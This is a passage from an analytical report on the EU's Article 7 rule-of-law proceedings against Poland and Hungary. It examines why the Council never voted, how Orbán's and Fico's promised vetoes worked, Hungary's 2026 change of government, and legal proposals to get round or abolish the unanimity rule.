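Fico may still have had a personal interest in making the promise. Some governments hesitated to act against Hungary because they feared setting a precedent that could later be used against them, according to European Pravda's *Will Hungary lose its EU veto power and which countries oppose it* (2025). Fico had grounds for the same fear, because in the month of his promise the Parliament criticised his plan to dissolve the special prosecutor's office that handled serious corruption. His public words fit either explanation, that he was protecting an ally or that he was protecting a rule he expected to need. If he was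 protecting the rule, this was still a form of mutual shielding, between a current target and a possible future one.

A reform that took the vote away from every state already under Article 7 would have removed Poland's protection of Hungary but not Slovakia's, because Slovakia was not under Article 7.

Other governments' positions were less clear. In May 2025 the Netherlands started a declaration condemning new Hungarian measures against LGBT+ people, and European Pravda reported that 20 countries signed it within a day. Apart from Hungary, the six that did not were Bulgaria, Croatia, Italy, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. Czechia signed, although people often group it with Hungary and Slovakia. Poland did not, although its government had no wish to protect Orbán. European Pravda wrote that a presidential run-off was days away and the Polish government probably wanted to keep a divisive subject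 out of the campaign. It added that Poland and Romania might eventually support sanctions.

So neither signing nor declining to sign committed a government to a particular vote under Article 7. Only Slovakia had publicly promised a veto. Czechia's position may have changed in December 2025, when Andrej Babiš returned as prime minister. He and Orbán had founded the Patriots for Europe, a right-wing alliance in the European Parliament, together. That made him a possible second protector during Orbán's last months in power, but a party alliance is much weaker evidence of a veto than Fico's promise.

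### The last hearings under Orbán

Ministers held the seventh hearing in June 2024, a month after the Polish case had closed and days before Hungary took over the Council's presidency. Hadja Lahbib, the Belgian minister chairing the hearing, cited Poland as an example of how quickly a willing government could get out of Article 7, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States highlight continuing concerns about rule of law in Hungary*. She hoped Hungary might do the same during its presidency. France's minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said member states recognised some effort on the courts but still had serious concerns, so the procedure should stay as it was. Hungary's minister, János Bóka, called the procedure political.

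Poland chaired the next hearing eleven months later, on 27 May 2025. Expectations were higher because of Orbán's actions that spring. European Movement Ireland's *Just the Facts* (2025) reports that in a March speech for Hungary's national day, he announced an Easter "house cleaning" that included a bill on the "transparency of public life". Zsiros wrote that the bill could restrict the work of foreign-funded media, and that ministers were also likely to raise the government's ban on the Budapest Pride march.

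The hearing again covered everything in the Parliament's proposal. According to the Council of the EU's *General Affairs Council, 27 May 2025* (2025), most of the discussion was about the constitutional system and its checks and balances, corruption, civic space, academic and media freedom, and LGBTQI rights. The summary of the June 2024 hearing reproduced in IEU Monitoring's *Article 7 procedure concerning Hungary* (2024) lists the same subjects in the same order. The stated aim was still to give ministers an up-to-date picture of the situation, and they took no vote. A diplomat had told Zsiros the day before that there was no clear majority even for a warning.

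Bóka said the procedure remained "a tool for political hysteria and pressure", according to Hungary Today's *Rule of Law Procedure against the Government* (2025). Judicial independence and freedom of assembly were now among the main subjects of the ninth hearing, on 21 October 2025, as the Council of the EU's *Nõukogu (üldasjad), 21. oktoober 2025* (2025) shows. Marie Bjerre, the Danish minister who chaired it, said afterwards that Hungary continued to reject the other governments' concerns, according to Agence Europe's *Hungary continues to reject concerns”, laments Marie Bjerre*.

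The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Flash Report on the Article 7 Procedure* (2026), a joint paper by Hungarian civil-society groups, notes that in seven years the Council had not even addressed recommendations to Hungary. A Slovak veto cannot explain this, because recommendations need the support of only four fifths of the Council's members.

### The Parliament asks for a breach finding

The Parliament had updated Sargentini's findings in September 2022, in a report that called Hungary an "electoral autocracy". In January 2024 it asked the European Council to determine whether Hungary had committed a serious and persistent breach.

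Tineke Strik, a Dutch Green member who now leads the file, drafted the Parliament's third report after a fact-finding visit to Hungary in April 2025. The Parliament approved it on 25 November 2025 by 415 votes to 193, with 28 abstentions, as Paulic reported in *European Parliament deplores deteriorating situation in Hungary*. Members condemned the Council's inaction, which Strik said in the debate was itself a violation of the rule of law. Members rejected a Green amendment calling to freeze up to 100% of Hungary's EU funds.

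The report again called for a breach finding. Sophie Wilmès, a Belgian liberal who followed the report for her political group, said that the Hungarian government had been given every opportunity to put things right and had chosen not to act. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary*, members also objected that Orbán had used his veto on aid to Ukraine and sanctions on Russia to extract concessions on the rule of law.

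The call had no legal force because only the Commission or nine member states could propose a breach finding. Neither did, and Fico's promise gave them an obvious reason not to try.

Csaba Dömötör, a Fidesz member of the European Parliament, said that the Parliament produced a report to discredit Hungary ahead of every general election, according to bne IntelliNews. Only the third report fits that claim, as it came five months before the election of April 2026. The Parliament adopted each of the other two about five months after a Hungarian general election.

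### Magyar's government and the campaign to close the case

Fidesz lost that election to Tisza, the centre-right party of Péter Magyar, who became prime minister in May 2026. Before he took office, Fidesz's members in the European Parliament asked for the procedure to end immediately. Their leader, Tamás Deutsch, wanted the civil liberties committee to draft a resolution closing it, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Brussels Abuses Its Power, Fidesz-KDNP Lawmakers Take Action* (2026).

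Magyar's government also moved quickly. It briefed ministers on the rule of law in May and more fully on 16 June, covering both its plans and the steps it had already taken. The Council of the EU's *General Affairs Council, 16 June 2026* (2026) calls the June briefing an update, not a hearing. Later that week Magyar met the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, and announced on Facebook that they had agreed the case should end by autumn. Metsola was more careful, saying that the Parliament was still assessing whether there were grounds to close it, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary nears exit from Article 7 procedure after Magyar-Metsola talks* (2026).

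The Hungarian Helsinki Committee and its partner civil-society groups thought June was too early for a decision. They reviewed the case area by area and found that much had improved in tone and practice, but most of the law had not changed.

| Area | Change by 8 June 2026 | Still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Courts | The new justice minister promised to restore independence | Any bill to do so |
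| Corruption | Hungary applied to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office | Details of the powers of planned new agencies |
| Media | State advertising spending stopped | New rules for public media and the regulator |
| Civil society | Smear campaigns largely ended | A wider review of the laws on associations |
| Law-making | A six-year state of emergency ended in May | Public consultation on several important bills |
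| LGBTQI rights | Hostile language left official communications | A clear commitment to repeal restrictive laws |

Some of these gaps were to be expected from a government a few weeks old. But Magyar, unlike Tusk in Poland, can amend the constitution, because Tisza won two thirds of the seats in the Hungarian parliament. He therefore cannot blame a hostile majority for laws that stay in force. The groups also saw a danger in this majority, because it leaves Hungary dependent on the governing party's self-restraint until stronger institutions exist.

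Strik said her team would use a checklist that included withdrawal of the law restricting children's access to content about homosexuality and gender transition, according to *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* (Genovese, 2026). When Genovese wrote, before the Parliament's planned mission to Hungary, the government had neither repealed the law nor said it would.

The mission took place in late October 2026. Its members saw many positive changes but still had concerns and expected further progress, according to Karóczkai (2026) in *Az EP-delegáció szerint sok pozitív változás történt Magyarországon, de maradtak még aggályaik*, a report for the Hungarian news site Index. On 6 November, Index reported that the European People's Party (EPP), the Parliament's largest group, believed a serious risk to the rule of law no longer existed in Hungary. Before a debate in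 the full Parliament on 24 November, the EPP Group's *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* called for an end to proceedings over what it described as past violations. Members from Tisza and Fidesz clashed in the debate, according to Karóczkai and Dózsa (2026) in *Az Európai Parlamentben szólalkoztak össze a tiszás és a fideszes képviselők*.

The EPP is not neutral, because Tisza belongs to it. Genovese wrote that the group wanted to secure a political victory for Magyar's party. According to Euronews, when the Socialists demanded more democratic reforms in December, the question had become tied up with talks over the Parliament's mid-term reshuffle, in which the groups share out its senior posts. The Socialists' objections may still be right, since the gaps that the Hungarian groups found in June were real, but both sides now had reasons to care about the outcome that had little to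 do with Hungarian courts.

### Who can close it

Article 7 has no rule for ending a procedure that has not led to a finding. In the Polish case, the Commission withdrew its own proposal. By the same logic, the Parliament can withdraw the proposal it adopted in 2018, and the political groups are acting on that assumption. Strik's team is to report on the October mission and recommend whether to end the case. Genovese reported that some officials thought a withdrawal was possible in December 2026, while Strik expected her report in early 2027.

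Magyar and Metsola cannot close the case by agreement, and the Commission cannot withdraw a proposal it did not make. The Council could settle the matter by voting down the risk finding. If it only stops holding hearings, the proposal remains pending.

The majority needed in the Parliament is less clear than the press coverage suggests. Genovese put it at 480 of the 719 members, two thirds of the whole Parliament. But if the treaty's rule for the Parliament's other Article 7 votes also covers a withdrawal, two thirds of the votes cast would be enough, provided at least 360 members voted in favour. It would then take 480 votes only if every member voted for or against.

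The EPP has 184 members and the three groups to its right have almost 200, according to Genovese's figures. If all of them voted to close the case, they would pass 360 by about 20 votes, but they would reach two thirds only if no more than about 190 members voted against. The other groups and the independents have roughly 335 members, so they could keep the case open if most of them voted no.

Socialists and liberals who did not want to declare Hungary's reforms sufficient could also let the withdrawal pass by abstaining, because under the 2021 judgment an abstention is not a vote cast. Orbán's government had gone to court to have abstentions counted. If it had won, closing the case would now be harder for Magyar.

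## Why the four-fifths vote was never held

Theuns, in *EU Free Trade Agreements and Democratic Justice*, reports the common view that the unanimity rule is the main reason the EU leaves Article 7 unused even where a breach seems clearest. That view is easy to defend for the breach finding, because one promised veto made any proposal pointless. The lack of a vote on the risk finding is harder to explain, because blocking that finding took six votes and Hungary and Poland had only one each in the other's case. In its 2022 resolution on the hearings, the European Parliament reminded ministers that they did not need unanimity to identify a risk, but they went on holding hearings and never voted.

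Either at least five other governments were also unwilling to support a risk finding, or enough governments were willing but chose not to use their majority, likely because of the veto at the next stage. If too few were willing, a lower threshold for the breach finding might have changed very little.

### Counting the votes

People close to the negotiations said there were not enough votes. *Article 7 TEU on the Agenda of the Council’s Rotating Presidency* (Coman and Thinus, 2024) draws on 12 interviews with diplomats and officials in Brussels in late 2022. One interviewee said the four-fifths majority was lacking, and another said this was why nobody had attempted a vote. In May 2025 an EU diplomat told Zsiros about Hungary: "I'm not sure that we at this stage have the required votes." European Pravda reached the same conclusion that week. In 2026, bne IntelliNews also attributed the stalemate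 to insufficient support among member states.

None of these sources gave a full list of governments for and against, and a diplomat from a hesitant government has a motive to blame a lack of votes. But governments' public actions also suggest that the votes were lacking.

| When | Case | What governments did | Number | Votes needed for a risk finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2018 | Poland | Questioned Poland at its first hearing | 15 | 22 of 27 |
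| 2021–22 | Hungary | Spoke at the busiest of its first four hearings | 17 | 21 of 26 |
| Late 2022 | Both | Belonged to or supported the "Rule of Law Friends" | 15 | 21 of 26 |
| May 2025 | Hungary | Signed the Dutch declaration on LGBT+ rights | 20 | 21 of 26 |

The "Rule of Law Friends" were an informal group of governments that prepared their questions together. Coman and Thinus list eleven western members, with Italy and Austria as supporters and Slovenia and Slovakia as recent arrivals. The hearing figures may be one too low, because the country chairing does not ask questions. They may also be too high, since asking a question does not commit a government to a vote.

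An abstention counts against a risk finding, so passive governments mattered as much as hostile ones. One diplomat described to Coman and Thinus "a group sitting there not doing much" because its members did not want to antagonise Poland and Hungary.

Seven states were likely to vote against the Commission's proposal on Poland, one more than needed to block it. Closa (2020), in *Institutional logics and the EU's limited sanctioning capacity under Article 7 TEU*, reports that Czechia, Croatia and Slovakia joined Hungary in opposing the first hearing in June 2018, and that Bulgaria abstained. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania signalled that they would want to vote against the proposal. A Bulgarian abstention in the four-fifths vote would have had the same effect as an eighth vote against.

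The opposition had grown since 2017, when outside observers still expected a warning to pass. According to Closa, only Hungary, Czechia and the United Kingdom supported Poland that year, directly or indirectly. *Europe’s defining choice on Poland*, an article from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Polish ministers had since put much energy into securing support before a possible Council vote. The foreign minister, Jacek Czaputowicz, raised the matter in Sofia, Berlin and Brussels. Bulgaria later abstained on the hearing, though nobody has shown that the lobbying changed a vote.

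The Baltic position was less firm than Closa's list suggests. Coman and Thinus heard that Latvia had supported one of the early hearings, which frustrated Poland, and that Lithuania regularly voted for hearings on Poland but declined to ask questions at them. A government could support further discussion without wanting a finding.

The count against Hungary came closest to four-fifths in May 2025, when 20 governments signed the Dutch declaration, one fewer than a risk finding needed. Of the six governments besides Hungary that did not sign, Poland and Romania were the likeliest to change sides. Either could have supplied the missing vote if all 20 signatories had also voted in favour. That is a large assumption, because condemning one law is much easier for a government than finding that a fellow member threatens the Union's values.

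### Did the veto on the second step discourage the first?

Governments may have held back partly because they knew a breach finding would be vetoed. A risk finding carries no penalty of its own, and much of its force comes from the threat that a breach finding and a suspension will follow. Once Orbán, and later Fico, had promised a veto, that threat was no longer credible, so a government that voted for a risk finding would have offended a partner and gained little.

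Closa finds that the Commission makes this kind of calculation, considering how much support it can expect from the Council before it triggers Article 7. He sees the same caution in how the Commission enforces the EU's limits on budget deficits. After ministers voted down its recommendations against France and Germany in 2003, he says, the Commission opened more than 38 deficit procedures without proposing sanctions again. His evidence is about the Commission anticipating what ministers would do, and does not show that ministers were anticipating a veto by national leaders. The closest thing to direct evidence about ministers is a Croatian diplomat's remark to Coman and Thinus that Croatia had intervened in a hearing two years earlier "and nothing happened. Why bother?"

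Evidence also suggests that a warning kept some value even without a penalty behind it. The Commission and the Parliament both asked for risk findings when a veto on any breach finding looked certain. Polish ministers would have had little reason to lobby against the vote if it had been harmless, and ECFR expected a finding to seriously damage Poland's reputation.

The veto could even have made a warning easier to support. A government that dislikes suspending a fellow member can vote for a warning more comfortably when it knows that suspension cannot follow. If leaders could find a breach by majority, the warning would be a step towards suspension, and some hesitant governments might be less willing to vote for it.

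For almost the whole of both cases, at least one other government was promising a veto, so the history cannot settle whether governments would have behaved differently without that promise.

### Party families and the Hungarian-Polish alliance

Another explanation is party politics. Kelemen, in *The European Union's Authoritarian Equilibrium*, argues that the EU is stuck in a stable situation in which some member governments can slide towards authoritarian rule. He blames the EU's "half-baked system of party politics" first. Parties in the European Parliament sit in cross-border groups, and a group gains from the seats of an authoritarian member party, while voters elsewhere hardly notice and do not punish the group. He also blames EU money, which helps such governments stay in office, and free movement, which lets discontented citizens leave. The political scientist Ulrich Sedelmeier has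 likewise argued that party groups protect governments in their own political family and act against those in others.

Fidesz sat with the European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, until March 2021. According to Closa, Fidesz's twelve seats helped the EPP keep a lead of 221 to 191 over the Socialists in the 2014–2019 Parliament, and the EPP gave Fidesz politicians senior posts. When the Parliament voted to open the case against Hungary in 2018, 57 EPP members voted against and 28 abstained. The EPP's protection of Fidesz may well explain why the case began only eight years after Orbán returned to power.

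Party protection explains much less of what happened in the Council afterwards. Law and Justice belonged to a smaller group, the European Conservatives and Reformists, and had no powerful party family to protect it, yet ministers never voted on Poland either. Fidesz lost its protection in 2021, and Orbán stayed in office for five more years without a Council vote on Hungary. Closa also notes that studies disagree on whether party ties affect Council decisions at all.

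The politics of individual governments made some difference. One diplomat told Coman and Thinus that Slovenia had moved from a "practically Orbánist" position to the group of active critics. Slovakia made the same move and then reversed it under Fico. Each change shifted one vote, which matters a great deal when one vote can block a decision and much less when blocking takes six.

Holesch and Kyriazi, in *Democratic Backsliding in the European Union*, treat the partnership between the Hungarian and Polish governments as itself a cause. They studied parliamentary debates and 508 newspaper articles from 2010 to 2019, mostly from right-leaning outlets. They found that Hungarian and Polish leaders protected each other in EU institutions, and that Law and Justice copied measures Fidesz had already tried. Fidesz, in turn, used Polish praise to justify its policies at home. Polish support began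 before Law and Justice took office. In 2012 Donald Tusk, then in his first period as prime minister, offered Orbán political support against the Commission.

They argue that having a reliable partner makes a government more ambitious and leads its opponents to see that any punishment will probably fail. They conclude that the Article 7 procedure could have gone much further without the veto.

That conclusion is persuasive for the breach finding, but the alliance was far too small to block a risk finding. The target state's partner had one vote. Czechia and Slovakia, the other members of the regional Visegrád Group, could bring the total to three, but blocking required six. Hungary and Poland did not always support each other either. In 2017 Hungary declined to vote against a second term for Tusk as president of the European Council, although Law and Justice strongly opposed it. The alliance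 ended when Tusk returned to government in Poland, and Hungary still did not face a vote.

### Consensus and control of the agenda

According to research that Coman and Thinus cite, the Council usually decides by consensus, which in practice means negotiating until no blocking minority is visible. A blocking minority was visible in both cases. Closa points out that a government can present the Council's refusal to act as approval of its conduct, so losing a vote would also have done harm. Even a chair who wanted a risk finding therefore had good reason not to call a vote without being sure of winning.

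This explains why a shortage of votes led to no vote rather than a failed one, but not why there was a shortage. Consensus was also not an absolute rule. The ambassadors who prepare Council meetings had openly disagreed over whether to hold the first hearing on Poland, and it took place anyway.

The presidency, which passes to a different member state every six months, has some control over what ministers discuss. Only four of the eleven presidency programmes from 2018 to mid-2023 mentioned Article 7, according to Coman and Thinus. Bulgaria and Austria tried to avoid the subject when the Polish case was new. Austria and Romania held no hearing on Hungary, citing the breadth of the Parliament's proposal and Hungary's lawsuit against it. During Slovenia's presidency in 2021, Hungary got a hearing replaced with a "state of play", a shorter and less formal update.

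But a reluctant presidency could not keep the subject off the agenda for long. The Commission or any member state can request an agenda item with 16 days' notice, and the ambassadors approve the agenda by simple majority. The Commission obtained the first and third hearings on Poland this way, and a majority of member states obtained the second. Removing an item from the agenda requires unanimity, which for once worked against the target state. When Poland asked to postpone its first hearing, some states agreed, but the Council of the EU recorded that the chair went ahead because there was no unanimity.

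The Parliament, which brought the case against Hungary, could not press ministers as the Commission had over Poland. The Council's lawyers advised that letting the Parliament take part in hearings would upset the balance between the institutions, and the final rules excluded it. The Commission refused to present the Parliament's case on its behalf. Only Poland therefore had to answer its accuser at the hearings, but neither case reached a vote. Finland's Council presidency made the rule of law a priority and held the first two hearings on Hungary, but it did not call a vote either.

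Hearings also gave governments an alternative to deciding. The law does not limit how many the Council can hold, according to European Movement Ireland's *Just the facts article 7 and Hungary's voting rights in the EU*. Most of the diplomats Coman and Thinus interviewed saw later hearings as a way to keep the procedure going. Some thought it was up to the Commission to act next, but knew it would not do so without support in the Council.

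### Fear of precedent and the price of a quarrel

Some governments may have protected the target state to protect themselves, which Closa calls "anticipated self-defence". Bulgaria appealed for solidarity with Poland because it saw the case as the first in a series of attacks on central and eastern European members. Closa finds a similar reluctance in Malta. Romania's government, which delayed the procedure during its presidency, faced criticism over its own courts and corruption. One diplomat told Coman and Thinus that every government asks itself, "Could such a process affect my country?" European Pravda attributed the hesitation over Hungary in 2025 to the same motive.

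A related worry concerned the EU's powers more than any one country. Britain and Bulgaria had both objected to giving EU institutions a greater say over national constitutions, and a government could hold that view even if it had no reason to fear Article 7 proceedings against itself.

Governments rarely admit that they fear setting a precedent, so the evidence for it is mostly indirect. The diplomats in the 2022 interviews refused to speculate about why others stayed silent, but they thought that governments' own rule-of-law problems had mattered more at the first hearings than at later ones. Closa suggests that the Baltic states feared scrutiny of their own policies, but that fear should have made them equally cautious about Hungary and Poland. Diplomats reported that the Baltic states were more active against Hungary because Poland was a close partner, which looks more like ordinary alliance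 politics than self-defence.

Quarrelling with the target state also made other negotiations harder. A government that wants something from the Council needs allies, and one interviewee told Coman and Thinus that files in the ambassadors' meetings ultimately come "together as a package". German diplomats feared that going further with Article 7 would disrupt all of the Council's work. Where the EU needs unanimity, a single angry government can block a decision. In 2020 Hungary and Poland together held up €1.8 trillion in budget and pandemic recovery money because they objected to linking it to the rule of law.

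Hungary used this power more and more in foreign policy. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in February 2025 that Hungary was blocking more than half of the EU's foreign policy decisions and that EU leaders were rewarding Orbán for it. A risk finding would have made this worse, since it leaves the target state with all its votes and vetoes. Hungary could have retaliated at once, and the other governments had no prospect of reaching the breach finding that would let them suspend its vote. In this respect the unanimity rule did discourage the first step, because it left the target state able to retaliate.

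No available account describes a deal in which governments dropped a planned risk finding to get a veto lifted, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The effect also had limits. Kelemen finds in *Will the EU Escape Its Autocracy Trap?* that the EU took a more robust approach to both countries from 2022, even though Hungary could still retaliate.

### What the two cases have in common

Poland and Hungary had different allies. The Baltic governments were reluctant to act against Poland but more willing to criticise Hungary. Italy joined other states in questioning both governments in 2022, but declined to sign the declaration against Hungary in 2025. The two cases also differed in proposer, party family and range of complaints. Any of these differences can explain delays or individual votes, but not why both cases had the same result.

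In both cases, some governments had no strong wish to save the target and no strong reason to vote against it. Some feared setting a precedent, some wanted help on another issue, and some valued their relations with a neighbour. Supporters of a finding needed some of these governments to reach four fifths, because an abstention had the same effect as a vote against. In late 2022, for example, the 15 governments in or close to the "Rule of Law Friends" needed six more votes, and only ten governments remained besides the target and its partner: Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta and Romania.

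The promised veto probably made these governments harder to win over, because supporters could not tell them that their vote would lead to anything. But it was probably not the main reason for their reluctance. Most of what they feared, including setting a precedent, damaging a friendship or losing an ally on another issue, would have been at least as serious if suspension had been a real possibility.

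### How much a lower threshold would have changed

The unanimity rule was enough to prevent suspension, but a four-fifths rule for the breach finding would probably have prevented it too. Governments that could not assemble 21 votes for a warning were unlikely to assemble them for the more serious finding that opens the way to sanctions. Poland and Hungary would probably have kept their votes even if Orbán and Fico had promised nothing.

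A two-thirds rule would have made the result less certain. It requires 18 votes whether 26 or 27 states take part. In 2018, ten states could have blocked a vote against Poland. Closa's seven likely opponents plus Bulgaria, Britain and Malta make ten, although the last three are doubtful. Against Hungary, the 15 governments that were active or supportive in late 2022 would have been three short, while the 20 signatories of May 2025 would have been two more than needed.

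These counts measure support for hearings, warnings and declarations, and some governments would surely have withheld their support in a vote that could lead to suspension. But research that Coman and Thinus cite finds that governments in the Council often join a majority once it has formed, to avoid blame for opposing it. Under a two-thirds rule, supporters would have needed to persuade fewer hesitant governments before the others had a reason to follow.

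## Proposals to get round or remove the unanimity rule

Lawyers were looking for a way round Hungary's promised veto more than a year before the Commission opened the Polish case. In October 2016, the American legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele made the best-known proposal, in Verfassungsblog's *Can Poland be Sanctioned by the EU?* She wanted the Commission to act against Poland and Hungary at the same time, so that neither could vote on the other.

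### Proceeding against two states at once

Scheppele's plan began with a risk finding against each country. Neither government could block the finding against the other on its own. Once the Council had made both findings, only the remaining members would vote on a breach finding against either country.

She argued that the logic of barring a state from voting on its own case also covers any state that the Council has already warned. Letting such a state judge another for the same offence would "make a mockery of European values". She also blamed the EU for its own predicament, because it had tolerated Hungary's conduct for years and so left Poland with a protector. Kochenov later made a similar criticism of the Commission, arguing that it had given one of two backsliding states a veto by acting only against the other.

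Scheppele returned to the subject with Laurent Pech, another legal scholar, in *Is Article 7 Really the EU's "Nuclear Option"?* (Verfassungsblog, 2018). They mentioned joint proceedings only as a possible way round the veto. They mainly argued that a warning is useful even if no breach finding can follow, because the target state's response can help the EU decide whether to bring court cases or withhold money.

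### The wording of Article 354

In 2016 Scheppele wrote that everyone assumed a target state had no vote on its own case, although the treaty did not say so. Manuel Müller replied under her post that Article 354 TFEU does say so. The correction weakens her argument. A court could extend an unwritten principle that nobody should judge their own case to a close ally, but the written exclusion refers to "the Member State in question", in the singular. Müller thought that barring a warned ally would suit the purpose of Article 7 but would be hard to base on its words. Another reader, Gábor Halmai, agreed that neither Article 7 nor Article 354 supports it.

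Kochenov, by contrast, thinks the same words in Article 354 clearly imply that when several states are under suspicion, none of them should be able to derail the procedure. He relies on *effet utile*, the principle that a court should read a provision in a way that lets it achieve its purpose. If two suspected states protected each other, unanimity would be impossible and Article 7 would be useless against both. He would leave the details to the Court of Justice.

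The narrower reading is more likely. A treaty provision that covers several states can use the phrase "one or more Member States", as Article 48(5) TEU does for countries that have difficulty ratifying an amendment. Article 4(2) TEU also requires the EU to respect the equality of its members. Under the broader reading, a state accused at the same time as its ally would lose a possible supporter that a state accused alone would keep. The ally would lose its vote before it was found to have done anything wrong, and it might not have voted as expected.

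Kochenov argues from the purpose of Article 7, but he also thinks the threshold for a breach finding is high in order to prevent over-policing. A reading that makes sanctions easier therefore serves one purpose of the article at the expense of another.

### When the ally would lose its vote

If the Court accepted the wider reading, it would have to decide when a state loses its vote on its ally's case. The proposed versions of the rule would have had very different effects. Scheppele wrote in one place of sanctions "pending" against both states and in another of a state that had "already been warned". Kochenov suggested either barring every state subject to Article 7(1) from voting or requiring the European Council to consider the breach findings together.

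| The ally loses its vote when | Who can bring this about | Effect on Poland and Hungary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone proposes a risk finding against it | The Commission, the Parliament or nine states | Neither could have voted on the other from September 2018 to May 2024 |
| The Council makes a risk finding against it | Four fifths of the Council | None, because the Council never voted |
| The European Council considers breach findings against both together | The Commission or nine states, by proposing both | None, because nobody proposed a breach finding |

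Only the first version would have worked given what happened, but it is also the easiest to abuse. Nine governments could take away another government's vote just by accusing it, and they would have a reason to keep a weak case open for as long as they wanted to stop that government from voting. The second version is fairer, but it requires the four-fifths majority that supporters of action could not get.

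Under the third version, both breach cases would have to be ready at the same time. If the European Council considered one state's case first and found no breach, that state would no longer be a target and could vote to protect the other. Any version that ties the exclusion to an open case has this weakness, because a government could make enough concessions to get its own case closed, recover its vote and protect its partner again.

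*Safeguarding Democracy in the European Union*, a study by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, accepts joint proceedings only if the violations in the two countries are closely connected and the governments are openly colluding to block the procedure. It takes these conditions from the lawyer Alexander Thiele. The foundation expects collusion to be hard to prove. Collusion would have been fairly easy to prove in this case, since both governments had publicly announced their promises, but a rule that punished such announcements would lead later governments to keep their promises secret.

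### Protecting states that are not targets

Joint proceedings work only if every protecting state is also subject to them. Slovakia, which protected Hungary from 2024, faced no proceedings. Removing Robert Fico's vote would have required a case against Slovakia, and opening one mainly to disqualify a voter would have been the kind of political use of the procedure that the unanimity rule is meant to prevent.

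The plan might well have failed against Poland and Hungary too. Closa identified seven states likely to oppose a risk finding on Poland. Excluding Hungary would have left six, any one of which could have vetoed a breach finding. The Heinrich Böll Foundation also noted that nobody could foresee whether other states would block the procedure.

Some of those governments might have given way. In *Suspend Hungary's Voting Rights to Save the EU's Credibility*, Landsbergis (2025), a former Lithuanian foreign minister, wrote that less committed governments might back down if they saw the EU making an example of Hungary. He described how Orbán, after months of objections, left the room in December 2023 so that the other leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine. A government that threatens a veto can therefore still let a decision through, and under Article 354 a protecting state would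 only need to abstain. But Landsbergis also wrote that Hungary was paid off for stepping aside, and that Article 7 becomes almost impossible to use once there is more than one rogue state.

### The duty of sincere cooperation

The duty of sincere cooperation in Article 4(3) TEU may also limit the veto. It obliges member states to help the EU carry out its tasks and to "refrain from any measure which could jeopardise the attainment of the Union's objectives".

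Arguments based on this duty have mostly concerned foreign policy. Andreu, in *Overcoming Hungary’s Abusive Use of the Veto in Accordance with the Treaties*, applied it to Hungary's repeated vetoes in the Council and the European Council. In a letter of February 2026, the Union of European Federalists (2026), which campaigns for a federal Europe, questioned whether a veto is still lawful when a government openly uses it for purposes unrelated to the decision, or when it frustrates a position on which the European Council has already agreed.

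Orbán's promise to Poland fits the first description quite well, because he justified it mainly by Hungary's own interest rather than by whether Poland was in breach. It does not fit the second, because the European Council had never agreed that Poland was in breach, and Orbán was promising to veto the vote that would have established this.

Violations of the duty would be hard to prove, and the duty would be hard to enforce. Article 7(2) says that the European Council "may" determine a breach, so a leader is entitled to look at the evidence and vote no. If a protecting state claimed to have done so, it would be hard to show otherwise, and the duty could be applied only to governments that admitted to other motives. The Commission could take such a government to the Court of Justice, but a ruling that it had acted disloyally would not change its vote into a yes, so there would still be no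 finding of a breach. The argument might give a hesitant leader a reason to abstain, but it would be unlikely to stop one who had already publicly promised a veto.

### Smaller penalties

In *A Legal Scalpel Instead of an Axe*, Rossi (2025), a professor of EU law, tried to make the breach finding easier to accept by reducing its consequences. Her target was Hungary's habit of vetoing foreign policy decisions, especially sanctions on Russia, and withdrawing the veto in return for concessions.

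Rossi argues that because Article 7(3) covers "certain" rights, the Council could suspend a single kind of vote, such as the vote on sanctions against other countries. It could do this as a general measure or case by case, just before the vote in question. The suspended right would not need to be related to the breach. If the European Council found that Hungary had undermined its judges' independence, the Council could still suspend Hungary's vote on Russia.

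Rossi adds that such a penalty would be proportionate, because a government that dislikes a foreign policy decision can already abstain under Article 31(1) TEU and not be bound by it. Hungary could choose to do that, or it could lose its vote and be bound anyway. She thinks a government that had been using its veto to please foreign friends might even welcome the suspension, since it would have an excuse for failing them.

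Her reading of Article 7(3) is sound, and some governments that were reluctant to act because suspension seemed so drastic might accept a narrower measure. But the Council can impose the measure only after a breach finding, which still needs unanimity, so a single determined protector can block it however many hesitant governments change their minds. In 2025 the most determined protector was Slovakia, which Rossi names as another country that might veto the Russian gas ban then under discussion. Fico would have had to let the EU remove a veto that was also useful to him. Case-by-case suspension would also look like removing a dissenter shortly before an important vote.

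The EU also penalised Hungary by withholding money, which no single government could block. Jankovský reports that in December 2022 the Council suspended €6.3 billion for Hungary under a regulation that protects the EU budget from rule-of-law violations, and that the Commission held back another €22 billion. But Hungary kept its vote and could bargain with it. A year later the Commission released €10.2 billion, which some observers believed was in exchange for Hungary's consent to the talks with Ukraine and to a €50 billion aid package. Jankovský argues that such a trade would have been impossible if the EU had suspended Hungary's vote.

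### Rewriting Article 7

If the present treaties offer no reliable way round the veto, the remaining option is to change them. Jankovský mentions two common proposals, to require a four-fifths majority or a qualified majority for the breach finding. In September 2023, a group of twelve experts appointed by France and Germany recommended four fifths, the majority already required for a risk finding.

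The European Parliament went further in the treaty amendments it proposed on 22 November 2023. The Court of Justice, rather than politicians, would decide whether a breach exists, after the Council referred the case by qualified majority. If the Court found a breach, the Council would have to take measures against the state concerned. Each step would have a six-month limit. The Parliament returned to the subject in October 2025 in a shorter and less specific resolution on preparing the EU for new members, *Institutional consequences of the EU enlargement negotiations* (2025).

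| | Present treaties | Parliament, November 2023 | Parliament, October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides that a breach exists | European Council | Court of Justice, at the Council's request | Court of Justice |
| Majority | Unanimity without the target state | Qualified majority in the Council to go to the Court | An end to unanimity, with no new majority named |
| Deadline | None | Six months for each step | "A clear time frame", with no length given |
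| Role of the Court | Reviews procedure if the target state asks | Rules on the breach | "Arbiter of violations" |

The Commission answered the second text in 2026 in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution*. It agreed that the EU must keep using Article 7 effectively, but said that organising the procedure was up to the Council and that some of the Parliament's ideas would need treaty change. It proposed no majority or deadline of its own.

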